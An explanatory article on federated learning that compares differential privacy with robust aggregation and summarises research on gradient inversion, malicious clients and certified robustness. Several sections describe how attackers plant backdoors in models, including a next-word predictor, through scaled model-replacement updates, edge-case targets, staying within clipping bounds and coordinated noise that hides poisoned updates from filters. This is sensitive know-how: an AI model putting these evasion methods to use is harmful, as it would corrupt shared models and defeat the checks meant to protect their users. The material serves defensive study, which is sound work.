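# Differential privacy and defences against malicious updates in federated learning

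## What do differential privacy and robust aggregation each do in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without those parties handing over the data. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates into a new model. An update can still reveal the data it was computed from, and the server cannot directly check that a client computed its update honestly.

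Differential privacy limits what a system can leak about any one person. It sets a mathematical bound on how much an output can depend on that person's data, and systems usually meet the bound by adding random noise. Robust aggregation protects against dishonest updates by replacing the server's plain average with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates cannot move far. Researchers mostly developed the two separately, but a system that learns from medical records or private messages may well need both.

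### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm. In each training round, the server sends the current model, a list of d numbers called parameters, to a random fraction of the n clients. Each chosen client uses a small batch of its own records to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the model's error fastest. It moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, repeats this over its data, and sends back the updated parameters. The server averages them across clients, giving more weight to clients with more records, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

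This procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client computes and sends a single gradient. Either way, an update is a vector with d entries, and d is large. Even the small image network that the Google team trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters.

Honest updates also differ, because each person's photos and typing are different. The literature calls this heterogeneity. It usually occurs both in "cross-device" systems, with up to millions of phones, and in "cross-silo" systems, with perhaps a few dozen organisations.

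### What an update gives away

The 2016 paper warns in a footnote that if a model's inputs are word counts and a client sends the gradient over all its text, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed.

Images can leak in a similar way. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attack networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit, and whose units pass on a signal only when their weighted input is positive. For a single record x, the update contains a gradient for each unit's weights, equal to c·x, and one for its offset, equal to c, where c is the rate at which the model's error changes with that unit's weighted input. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. In a batch, the contributions of several records add up, so the division works only at a unit that a single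 record activates. The attack subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the gradients, then repeats the division at units left with only one record. A server that only observes honest training recovers 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, after one round.

It is less clear how often this would work in practice. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied a different family of attacks, in which the server starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. They judged these attacks unlikely to succeed against modern image networks, even when the update came from one image. The two findings are compatible, because the dividing attack needs a particular first layer and a single gradient, while Valadi and colleagues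 did not consider closed-form attacks or attackers who have a model of what the client's data look like. The risk therefore depends heavily on the architecture and on what the client sends, and an operator who has not checked these cannot assume safety. Uncertainty about the risk can itself hinder a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose patient information, and the project ended without an extension.

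Besides reconstructing data in full, an attacker may infer whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) or some general property of a client's data. Hiding the updates from the server would not be enough, because the finished model also leaks information. The US standards agency NIST warns that trained models can reveal whole images and snippets of text.

Most of this work assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server could alter the model it sends out so that the updates leak more information, although clients that can audit the model may notice, as *TIGER* (2026) points out.

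### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client may send any vector. The older term is "Byzantine", from a classic problem in distributed computing. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) describes the usual worst case, in which such clients know the algorithm, collude, and tailor their messages. A weaker attacker can only corrupt the records on a device that otherwise runs the training code correctly.

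Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model inaccurate on everything or to stop training from converging. A backdoor attack makes the model err only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a photo. A backdoored model can behave normally on ordinary inputs, so its test accuracy may look fine. Researchers therefore measure untargeted attacks by the loss of accuracy, and backdoors by the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

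A single attacker can control the result of plain averaging. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. If the other clients' updates sum to s and the attacker wants the average of all n updates to equal v, it can send n·v − s. Unequal weights do not prevent this, since the attacker can scale its vector to make up for a small weight.

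Such a vector is usually enormous, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that robust methods easily remove updates so far from the honest ones. Competent attackers send updates that are closer. *XFED* (2026) divides their methods into attacks that work without knowledge of the server's rule and attacks built to defeat a particular rule, and both kinds have got past published defences. These attacks exploit the spread among honest updates, since a harmful vector within this spread looks much like an update from an unusual but honest client.

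### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

The formal definition compares two worlds. Let D and D′ be adjacent datasets, meaning that they differ in one protected unit, such as one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 means that one person's data can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times. δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls ε up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable, and treats anything above that as weak on its own.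 The limit of 10 seems to come more from common practice than from the definition, since it allows a factor of 22,000.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. It also holds after later processing, so the server can filter, average or publish a private output without weakening the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data.

How much noise the guarantee needs depends on sensitivity, the most that the released quantity can change between adjacent datasets. Call the quantity g(D) and its sensitivity Δ. The Gaussian mechanism releases

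g(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²I),

which means that it adds an independent draw from a bell curve, with standard deviation σΔ, to every coordinate. For ε below 1, the choice σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε suffices. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives σ ≈ 9.7, so the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation nearly ten times the sensitivity. The length of the whole noise vector is about σΔ√d. For the digit-reading network above, √d is roughly 1,290.

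A gradient has no natural maximum length, so its sensitivity is unbounded until the system imposes a limit. Clipping imposes one by replacing a vector u with u · min(1, C/‖u‖). With C = 1, a vector of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a vector of length 0.8 is unchanged. Adding or removing one clipped vector then changes a sum by at most C. Choosing C is difficult because a low bound distorts many honest updates and a high one requires more noise.

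Abadi and colleagues combined these pieces into DP-SGD, which is still the standard private training method. Each step draws a random sample of records, clips each record's gradient, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and updates the model with the noisy average. A year later, *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to federated averaging by clipping each client's whole update instead of each record's gradient.

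### How the privacy loss adds up

Every round releases something new about the same data, so the privacy losses accumulate. The simplest way to estimate the total is to add the ε values, so a hundred rounds at 0.1 each give 10. This is too pessimistic because the loss in each round is random and is unlikely to be high in every round. Also, a round reveals nothing about records the server did not sample, and an observer does not know which records the server sampled.

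The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues uses both facts. In their analysis, for suitable settings, the total ε after T steps grows in proportion to the sampling rate times √T. In their example of 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the records, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. Only the proof differs between the two figures, since the training and the noise are the same. A reported ε is thus an upper bound that depends on the accounting, and two papers' values are hard to compare unless they use the same accounting.

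Sampling matters just as much in federated training. With a million clients, 1,000 of them sampled in each round, and noise equal to the sensitivity, the 2017 language-model paper gives ε = 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 8.13 after a million. If the server samples 10,000 clients per round instead, ε is 3.06 after 1,000 rounds and 187 after a million.

### Whose data, and protected from whom

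An ε value is hard to interpret without knowing what unit it protects. Adjacent datasets differ in one record under record-level privacy and in all of one client's data under client-level privacy. *The Local Model*, a page from the open-source privacy project OpenDP, gives the example of taxi trips. If a person takes at most ten trips, then at the same ε, protecting one trip needs a tenth of the noise needed to protect the person.

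Client-level privacy is the natural choice for a phone keyboard, because a user may type the same password or name many times. For hospitals, Gu, Li and Xiong (2023) argue in *DP-BREM* for record-level privacy, since each record belongs to a patient and the hospital's participation is hardly a secret. Record-level privacy also needs much less noise. If a hospital averages 100 clipped gradients, adding or removing one record shifts that average by about C/100, whereas the hospital's entire update can have length C.

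The other distinction is whether clients have to trust the server. Under central privacy, clients send their true updates to the server, which adds noise to the aggregate. Under local privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the guarantee also holds against the server, but the sum contains more noise. Gu and colleagues explain that if each of n clients adds noise of standard deviation σ, instead of the server adding that much once to the sum, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √n·σ. With 100 clients, that is ten times what the server would have added.

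With a trusted server and very many clients, a model can be trained with differential privacy and lose little accuracy. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on text from 763,430 users and reached 17.5% accuracy both with client-level (4.6, 10⁻⁹)-differential privacy and without it. The private run needed roughly 60 times the computation and used about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, far more clients than a group of twenty hospitals would have.

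### The standard aggregation rules

The baseline aggregation rule is the mean, where the server adds the updates and divides by their number. This uses every honest client's information and averages out their random errors, but a single client can shift the result to any value.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median keeps the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed how accurate these rules are when all honest clients draw their records from the same source. If f of the n clients are malicious and each client has m records, the trimmed mean's error is of order (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm), ignoring logarithms. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from nm records. The first is the error the attack adds, which shrinks with more records per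 client but not with more clients if the malicious share stays the same. The median's error can be larger by a term of order 1/m, but the median needs weaker assumptions.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole update vectors. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates, which uses more of the honest clients' work. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation time grows with n².

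Norm clipping still averages the updates, but first scales any update with norm above C down to norm C. One client can then contribute at most C/n to the average of n updates, and f clients acting together can contribute at most fC/n. Differential privacy uses the same operation to limit sensitivity.

Similarity-based filtering scores each update by how closely its direction matches a reference, and drops or down-weights updates that score low. The reference may be a gradient that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset. Allouah and colleagues class such methods as "suspicion-based" defences and caution that they depend on clients having similar data, or on a trusted dataset that the server may not have.

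A one-dimensional example shows how the aggregation rules respond. Four honest clients send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and a fifth client is malicious.

| Rule | Result if the fifth client sends −20 | Result if it sends −2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | −399.2 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
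| Norm clipping (C = 1.5), then mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker could make the mean exactly −1 by sending −9. It has far less control over the median, which stays between 0.9 and 1.0 whatever it sends. Those limits are values sent by honest clients, so the protection depends on how closely the honest clients agree. If they had sent −3, 0, 2 and 5, the attacker could have placed the median anywhere from 0 to 2.

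Robust rules also introduce error when nobody attacks. Allouah and colleagues give the example of incomes, where a few high earners pull the mean well above the median, so a server that uses the median to estimate the mean gets an answer that is too low. Clients with rare data may suffer in the same way, since their honest updates look like outliers.

### Who sees the updates, and who adds the noise

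All of these rules except norm clipping need to compare individual updates, but only some privacy designs let the server see them. The design in the last row of the table relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

| Arrangement | Who sees individual updates | Who adds noise | Can the server inspect a client's update? |
|---|---|---|---|
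| No privacy protection | The server | Nobody | Yes |
| Central privacy | A trusted server | The server, to the aggregate | Yes |
| Local privacy | Only the client sees its true update | Each client, before sending | Only a noisy version |
| Secure aggregation with client noise | Only the client sees its true update | The clients, each adding a share | No, though clients can attach cryptographic proofs about it |

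Where clients add the noise, a malicious client can also leave it out, or send something else and pass it off as noise.

Differential privacy limits how much the result reveals about any one person's data, while robust aggregation limits how far one client's update can shift the result. Both methods restrict a single participant's influence, and both can use clipping to do so, but they can still conflict.

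## Can clipping and noise alone limit a malicious client?

Differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the trained model, so a server that already provides it might need no separate defence against malicious clients. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on backdoor attacks, and mostly with a trusted server that clips the updates and adds the noise. In these tests, clipping often provided most of the protection. Adding enough noise to give a useful guarantee against several attackers also made the model much less accurate on all but the easiest tasks.

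### How each step weakens an attack

Many backdoor attacks depend on large updates. In a model-replacement attack, the attacker trains a backdoored copy of the current model and multiplies the difference between the two by the number of clients in the round, so that averaging doesn't dilute it. The new model ends up close to the backdoored copy if the honest updates are small, as they usually are late in training. With 30 equally weighted clients in a round, the attacker has to multiply by 30. If the server clips every update to a length of at most 3, the attacker can move that round's average by no more than 0.1.

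Suppose the server clips each update to norm C, sums the updates, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate. If f malicious clients all push in the same direction, they can move the sum by up to fC. The noise vector as a whole is very long, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only σC. One such push is therefore hard to distinguish from noise when σ is much larger than f.

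Noise is less effective against an attacker who takes part in many rounds. Over T rounds, the malicious updates add up to TfC, while the noise partly cancels and grows only to about σC√T. The malicious total is then about f√T/σ times the size of the noise. With one attacker in each of 300 rounds and σ = 2.5, that ratio is about 7. This calculation ignores the honest clients, whose updates may counteract the attack.

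### What the guarantee implies for several attackers

A client-level guarantee gives a bound that does not depend on the attack. Let S be the set of models that are bad in some specified way, such as all models that label a certain trigger image as a cat. Let p be the probability that training without the malicious clients produces a model in S. One extra client turns the dataset into an adjacent one, so by the definition of differential privacy the probability is now at most e^ε·p + δ. With a second client, the same step gives

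e^ε(e^ε·p + δ) + δ = e^(2ε)·p + (1 + e^ε)δ,

and after f clients

Pr[bad model] ≤ e^(fε)·p + δ·(e^(fε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy, and theorems linking privacy with robust statistics build on the same idea. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses group privacy to derive guarantees against malicious clients.

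If p is 1%, ε is 0.5 and four clients are malicious, e^(fε) is e², or about 7.4, so the chance of a bad model is at most about 7.4% plus 9.8δ. The 9.8δ term is negligible at δ = 10⁻⁵, but it may matter in a small federation because researchers often set δ near one divided by the number of clients. Xie and colleagues use δ = 0.0029 for 200 clients, which would add 2.9 percentage points here.

The table gives the highest possible chance of a bad model for other values, starting from 1% and ignoring δ.

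| ε | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% | no limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 55% | no limit |
| 3 | 20% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 3, the bound for two attackers already exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Practitioners often accept ε values up to 10 for privacy, so a model can meet an accepted privacy standard and still have no useful guarantee against a small group of malicious clients.

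The bound also depends on what counts as one change in the privacy analysis. The calculation above compares training with and without the f clients, but an operator may want to compare an attack with a run in which the same clients behaved honestly. If the analysis only covers adding or removing a client, swapping an honest client for a malicious one takes two changes, a removal and an addition. The exponent becomes 2fε, and the 7.4% in the example rises to 55%.

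### Why the server has to enforce it

The group-privacy bound covers arbitrary behaviour by malicious clients only because they control neither the clipping nor the noise. The server clips whatever vector a client sends, then adds noise that the client cannot predict or remove. The server handles a malicious message like any other value that a client's data might have produced. Xie and colleagues accordingly let attackers change their data and model weights at will, but assume that a trusted server clips and adds noise correctly.

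If clients do their own clipping or add their own noise, a malicious client can skip either step. Without clipping, the sensitivity has no limit. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested a local setup in which each client ran DP-SGD on its own device. The backdoor became more successful when the malicious clients opted out of DP-SGD. The honest clients' privacy protection still reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from about 96% to 76% on a digit-recognition task with 30 malicious clients out of 100.

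A record-level guarantee may not limit a malicious client, even one that runs the privacy code correctly, because the group-privacy bound then depends on the number of poisoned records rather than the number of malicious clients. If a client poisons 100 records at a record-level ε of 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Xie and colleagues also analysed this case, assuming that attackers follow the protocol and corrupt only their data. In a test with ten clients, their guarantee covered at most about 12 poisoned records, far fewer than a single client held.

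### What the backdoor experiments found

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports an early test of client-level clipping and noise. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 out of 1,000). Clipping weakened the backdoor more than noise did, because a backdoored model is unusually far from the current one. Clipping bounds and noise levels strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

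A year later, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic. They divided EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among 3,383 clients, each with about 100 images by one writer. The server sampled 30 clients per round. The attackers tried to make the model classify 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those same 7s.

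In the main tests, one attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients. Without any defence, the attack weakened once attackers made up less than 1% of clients. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so a clipping bound of 3 barely changed them. It stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor on its own, but adding Gaussian noise, with a stated variance of 0.025 per coordinate, weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy.

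Sun and colleagues called this combination "weak" differential privacy. They chose the noise to stop the attack and reported no ε. They gave their results as plots, but according to Naseri and colleagues, the bound of 3 reduced attack success from 89% to 5%.

Naseri and colleagues then compared these defences with proper privacy guarantees. On EMNIST they used 2,400 clients and sampled 1% of them per round. The attackers changed one corner pixel from black to white, aiming to make the model read any digit with that change as 0. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, they used 100 clients and sampled ten per round, and the attacker labelled red cars as cats. In every round, one of the sampled clients was malicious. Each figure below is an average over five runs of 300 rounds.

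| Dataset | Defence | Clipping bound | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | None | – | 88% | 92% |
| EMNIST | Clipping only | 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| EMNIST | Clipping only | 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| EMNIST | Clipping and weak noise | 5 | 16% | about 90% |
| EMNIST | Central privacy, ε = 3 | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| EMNIST | Central privacy, ε = 8 | 5 | 38% | 83% |
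| CIFAR10 | None | – | 90% | 84% |
| CIFAR10 | Clipping only | 10 | 26% | unchanged |
| CIFAR10 | Clipping and weak noise | 10 | 14% | little changed |
| CIFAR10 | Central privacy, ε = 2.8 | 10 | 8% | 78% |
| CIFAR10 | Central privacy, ε = 6 | 15 | 48% | 82% |

Local differential privacy had a similar effect when the attackers complied with it, but it reduced accuracy more. Attack success fell to 10% on both datasets, at ε = 3 on EMNIST and ε = 2.5 on CIFAR10, with accuracy on the main task at 62% and 67% respectively.

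### Separating the clipping from the noise

Naseri and colleagues conclude that central differential privacy defends better than clipping alone. This holds for the lowest attack success rates they report, but their comparison changes both the privacy level and the clipping bound. On EMNIST, attack success falls from 38% to 6% when ε drops from 8 to 3 and the clipping bound drops from 5 to 3. Lowering the bound by the same amount without any privacy noise cuts attack success from 37% to 7%, so tighter clipping may explain most of the drop.

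Isolating the effect of the noise requires holding the clipping bound fixed. On EMNIST with a bound of 3, the noise for ε = 3 lowered attack success by one percentage point and ordinary accuracy by about 12, a very bad trade-off if robustness is the only aim. On CIFAR10 with a bound of 10, the noise lowered attack success from 26% to 8% and accuracy by about six points. The weak noise achieved much of that reduction in attack success with little loss of accuracy.

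Noise also partly protected a next-word prediction model trained on Reddit comments from 51,548 clients. The attackers wanted the model to complete three sentences about London with words of their choice. With a clipping bound of 10, their success rates were 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding noise for ε = 1.2 reduced these rates to 40%, 39% and 50%, while next-word accuracy fell from 20% to 16%.

In a fourth task, the model had to tell positive from negative tweets. Central privacy at ε = 2.2 reduced attack success from 95% to 15%, but accuracy on ordinary tweets fell from about 80% to 55%, only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

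The defence weakened as the share of malicious clients grew. With 10 malicious clients out of 100 on EMNIST, all taking part in every round, central differential privacy at ε = 3 cut attack success from 67% to 20% and ordinary accuracy from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR10, with the same share and ε = 2.8, attack success fell from about 58% to 30%.

Group privacy cannot explain these reductions, because with ten attackers at ε = 3 its bound is a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The model resisted the attacks that were tested, but the theory does not rule out more effective ones.

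### Certificates against any attack

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. The method of Xie and colleagues derives one from the privacy guarantee and the model's confidence. Because private training is random, they average the model's confidence over many training runs. Let F_A be the average confidence in the most likely class for some input, and F_B the average for the runner-up. By group privacy, f malicious clients can shrink F_A by at most a factor e^(fε) and raise F_B by at most the same factor. Ignoring δ, the prediction therefore cannot change as long as

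f < ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε).

For F_A = 0.9, F_B = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 2.2, so the certificate covers two malicious clients. Halving ε would double the limit to 4.4 if F_A and F_B stayed the same. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence. More privacy therefore improves the certificate only until the loss of confidence outweighs the gain from the smaller ε. If F_A and F_B moved to 0.7 and 0.3, the limit at ε = 0.25 would be 1.7, and the certificate would cover only one client.

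Xie and colleagues found this pattern in experiments that divided two image collections among 200 clients. They mostly used two-class tasks, telling 0 from 1 in MNIST (another set of handwritten digits) and aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR. On MNIST, the certificates covered the most malicious clients at ε ≈ 0.63, about four (2% of the total) for at least some test images. Without an attack, accuracy was 99.7% with no privacy, 97.4% at ε ≈ 0.63 and 72.8% at ε ≈ 0.28.

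Results were worse on the harder tasks. On CIFAR, the best ε for certification was about 0.15, which gave 64.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% without privacy. On tweets from 805 clients, the best ε was about 0.22, which gave accuracy near 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. Both tasks have two classes, so these models were not much better than guessing. When clients' data differed more, the certificates covered fewer attackers because the model was less accurate and less confident.

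Measured performance under attack was much better than the certificates guaranteed. The next table shows robust accuracy, which Xie and colleagues use in place of attack success, on CIFAR. The attackers planted a backdoor and multiplied their updates by 100. The private model has ε ≈ 0.53, and its predictions average 100 trained models.

| Malicious clients (of 200) | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Private training, measured | Private training, certified |
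|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 0% |

The median matched private training here without adding any noise. Private training did better against an attack that directly optimises the malicious updates, reaching 84.7% accuracy with ten attackers, compared with 80.9% for the median. Private training also needs no estimate of the number of attackers, unlike the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

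However, the comparison does not separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, and clipping alone would have removed most of the advantage of multiplying an update by 100. Xie and colleagues say that clipping made this multiplication ineffective.

The gap between the measured 87% and the certified 0% could mean that attackers can do much more damage than these attacks did, or that the proof overestimates the damage they can do. Xie and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

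Computing a certificate also requires many training runs, each of which uses the clients' data again. Each model was trained 1,000 times to estimate the average confidence. If one simply adds the privacy losses, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 give a total ε of 630. A smaller version on CIFAR used 70 runs at ε ≈ 0.145, for a total of about 10, and still covered about four attackers, though with only 80% statistical confidence. An operator who trains only once keeps the original privacy guarantee but has no reliable estimate of F_A and F_B from which to compute the certificate.

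### Tighter proofs in 2026

The group-privacy bound is pessimistic partly because of how it is proved. A single pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise only coarsely, and group privacy adds up the worst case for each client. For example, one noisy sum with σ ≈ 9.7C, where C is the clipping bound, has ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Four malicious clients can shift that sum by at most 4C, and for Gaussian noise the effect of this shift on any probability can be calculated exactly. A 1% chance of a bad output can rise to at most about 2.8%, whereas the group-privacy bound for the same noise and attackers is 7.4%.

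*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops this idea for full training runs. It replaces the single (ε, δ) pair with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, and derives the tightest possible certificates of this kind for DP-SGD when an attacker adds or removes training records. Treating additions and removals separately improves the bound further.

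The 2026 work also addresses a mismatch between backdoor attacks and how researchers certify resistance to them. A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later adds a trigger to the input. Xie and colleagues report certified accuracy on clean test inputs, so their figures do not show whether the prediction stays the same when the trigger is added. The newer method also adds noise to the test input and combines both sources of randomness in one certificate. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use ordinary centralised training with an attacker who controls records, so they do not certify robustness to malicious clients in a federated system. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) continues related work with *f*-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions.

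Tighter proofs can raise the number of attackers a certificate covers at a given noise level, but they do not make the model more accurate or robust.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

The good results for clipping and weak noise depend partly on which backdoor the attacker chooses. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced "edge-case" backdoors, which target valid inputs that are very unlikely to occur in the honest clients' data. One example makes an image classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks, and another makes a model classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

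Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, honest clients could hold the targeted 7s, correctly labelled.

The attacker does not need a very large update either. In one version of the attack, it trains normally on a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones. In another, it knows the clipping bound and repeatedly moves its model back to within that distance of the current global model during training, so the server's clipping leaves its update unchanged.

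Wang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, if small changes to an input can fool a model, a correspondingly small change to its parameters can give it a backdoor. Such input changes can fool most image networks, so a low clipping bound does not rule out a backdoor, although it may force the attacker to use more rounds.

In their experiments on image, handwriting and text tasks, attacks succeeded when malicious clients made up just 0.5–1% of the total. The attacks withstood norm clipping and the weak noise that Sun and colleagues had used. This seriously undermines the claim that these two steps suffice in practice. It does not contradict the group-privacy theorem, because weak noise does not give a small ε.

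The theorem may nevertheless offer less protection for rare inputs, because it limits the error under attack only to a multiple of the error without an attack. Suppose private training already gives a rare input the attacker's chosen label in 20% of runs. With ε = 0.5 and four attackers, the bound is 0.2 × 7.4, which is more than 1 and so provides no guarantee.

A server could also filter out malicious updates before averaging. Krum and Multi-Krum, two such filters, did not stop the edge-case attacks, and Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out attackers also excluded honest clients with unusual data. Filtering is even harder when clients add the noise themselves. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise can hide backdoored updates from the filters.

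## How does noise added by clients hide malicious updates?

A server can filter out malicious updates only if they look different from honest ones. When each client adds its own privacy noise, the noise may be many times larger than the update itself, making all the submissions look almost equally random. Malicious clients that add the required noise are therefore harder to detect, though the noise also weakens their attack. Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that they can largely avoid this trade-off by coordinating their noise.

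### Distances and angles between noisy updates

Many filters compare updates in pairs, using the distance or the angle between two vectors. They usually measure the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Malicious clients that plant the same backdoor tend to send similar updates. Without noise, those updates lie close together and have high cosine similarity, so a filter can pick out the group.

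Independent noise removes this pattern because a model has so many parameters. The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. If the vectors are independent noise, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. In d dimensions, the cosine of two such vectors is typically within about 1/√d of zero. The length of each noise vector grows with √d, so whatever two updates have in common makes up only a small part of two long, almost perpendicular vectors.

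Suppose that a client averages b clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/b to each coordinate, as in DP-SGD. If two clients' updates contain the same signal of length s, their expected cosine is about

s² / (s² + dσ²C²/b²).

The table applies this to a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, a clipping bound C of 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 1. The signal has length 1, the most that clipping allows. These figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

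| | Batch of 20 records | Batch of 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each coordinate (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Length of the whole noise vector | 50 | 5 |
| Expected cosine of two updates with the same signal | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Chance spread of that cosine | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Squared distance between updates with the same signal | 5,000 | 50 |
| Squared distance between updates with opposite signals | 5,004 | 54 |
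| Chance spread of the squared distance | 7 | 0.07 |

With batches of 20, the expected cosine between two updates is less than half the spread caused by chance, so it is almost impossible to tell from one pair of updates whether they share a signal. Distance is no more useful, because even opposite signals add only 4 to the squared distance, which varies by about 7 by chance.

With batches of 200, the noise vector is a tenth as long, and the expected cosine is nearly 40 times the chance spread. A client with ten times as many records can use this larger batch at the same sampling rate, which keeps the record-level privacy guarantee the same. Clients with plenty of data can therefore send updates that a filter can compare while keeping strong privacy.

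The noise hinders the filter much more than it hinders the attack. With batches of 20, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05 along any single direction, while the signal has length 1. If the server knew the direction of the backdoor, it could measure each update along that direction, and a backdoored update would stand out by 20 standard deviations. Without knowing the direction, the server has to compare whole vectors, and the noise in the other 999,999 directions hides the difference.

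Training accumulates updates from many clients over many rounds, so a backdoor can build up in the model even though no single update looks suspicious.

### An earlier version: false traffic data

Researchers studied how privacy noise can mask false data before anyone applied the idea to backdoors in federated learning. Giraldo, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2017) wrote about it in *Security vs. privacy*. In *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy*, Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues (2020) worked out how much false data an attacker can hide.

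They considered a system that collects readings with noise added for privacy and raises an alarm when a reading looks abnormal. The attacker replaces the readings with false ones, chosen to move the average as far as possible from the truth while keeping the distribution close to the normal one. To stay close, the attacker keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions to at most γ. This divergence measures how easily a statistical test can tell them apart.

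For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best attack keeps the shape of the noise and shifts its mean by

σ√(2γ).

At γ = 0.1, for example, the attacker can hide a shift of about 0.45σ. Since σ is inversely proportional to ε in the standard Gaussian mechanism, halving ε doubles the shift the attacker can hide.

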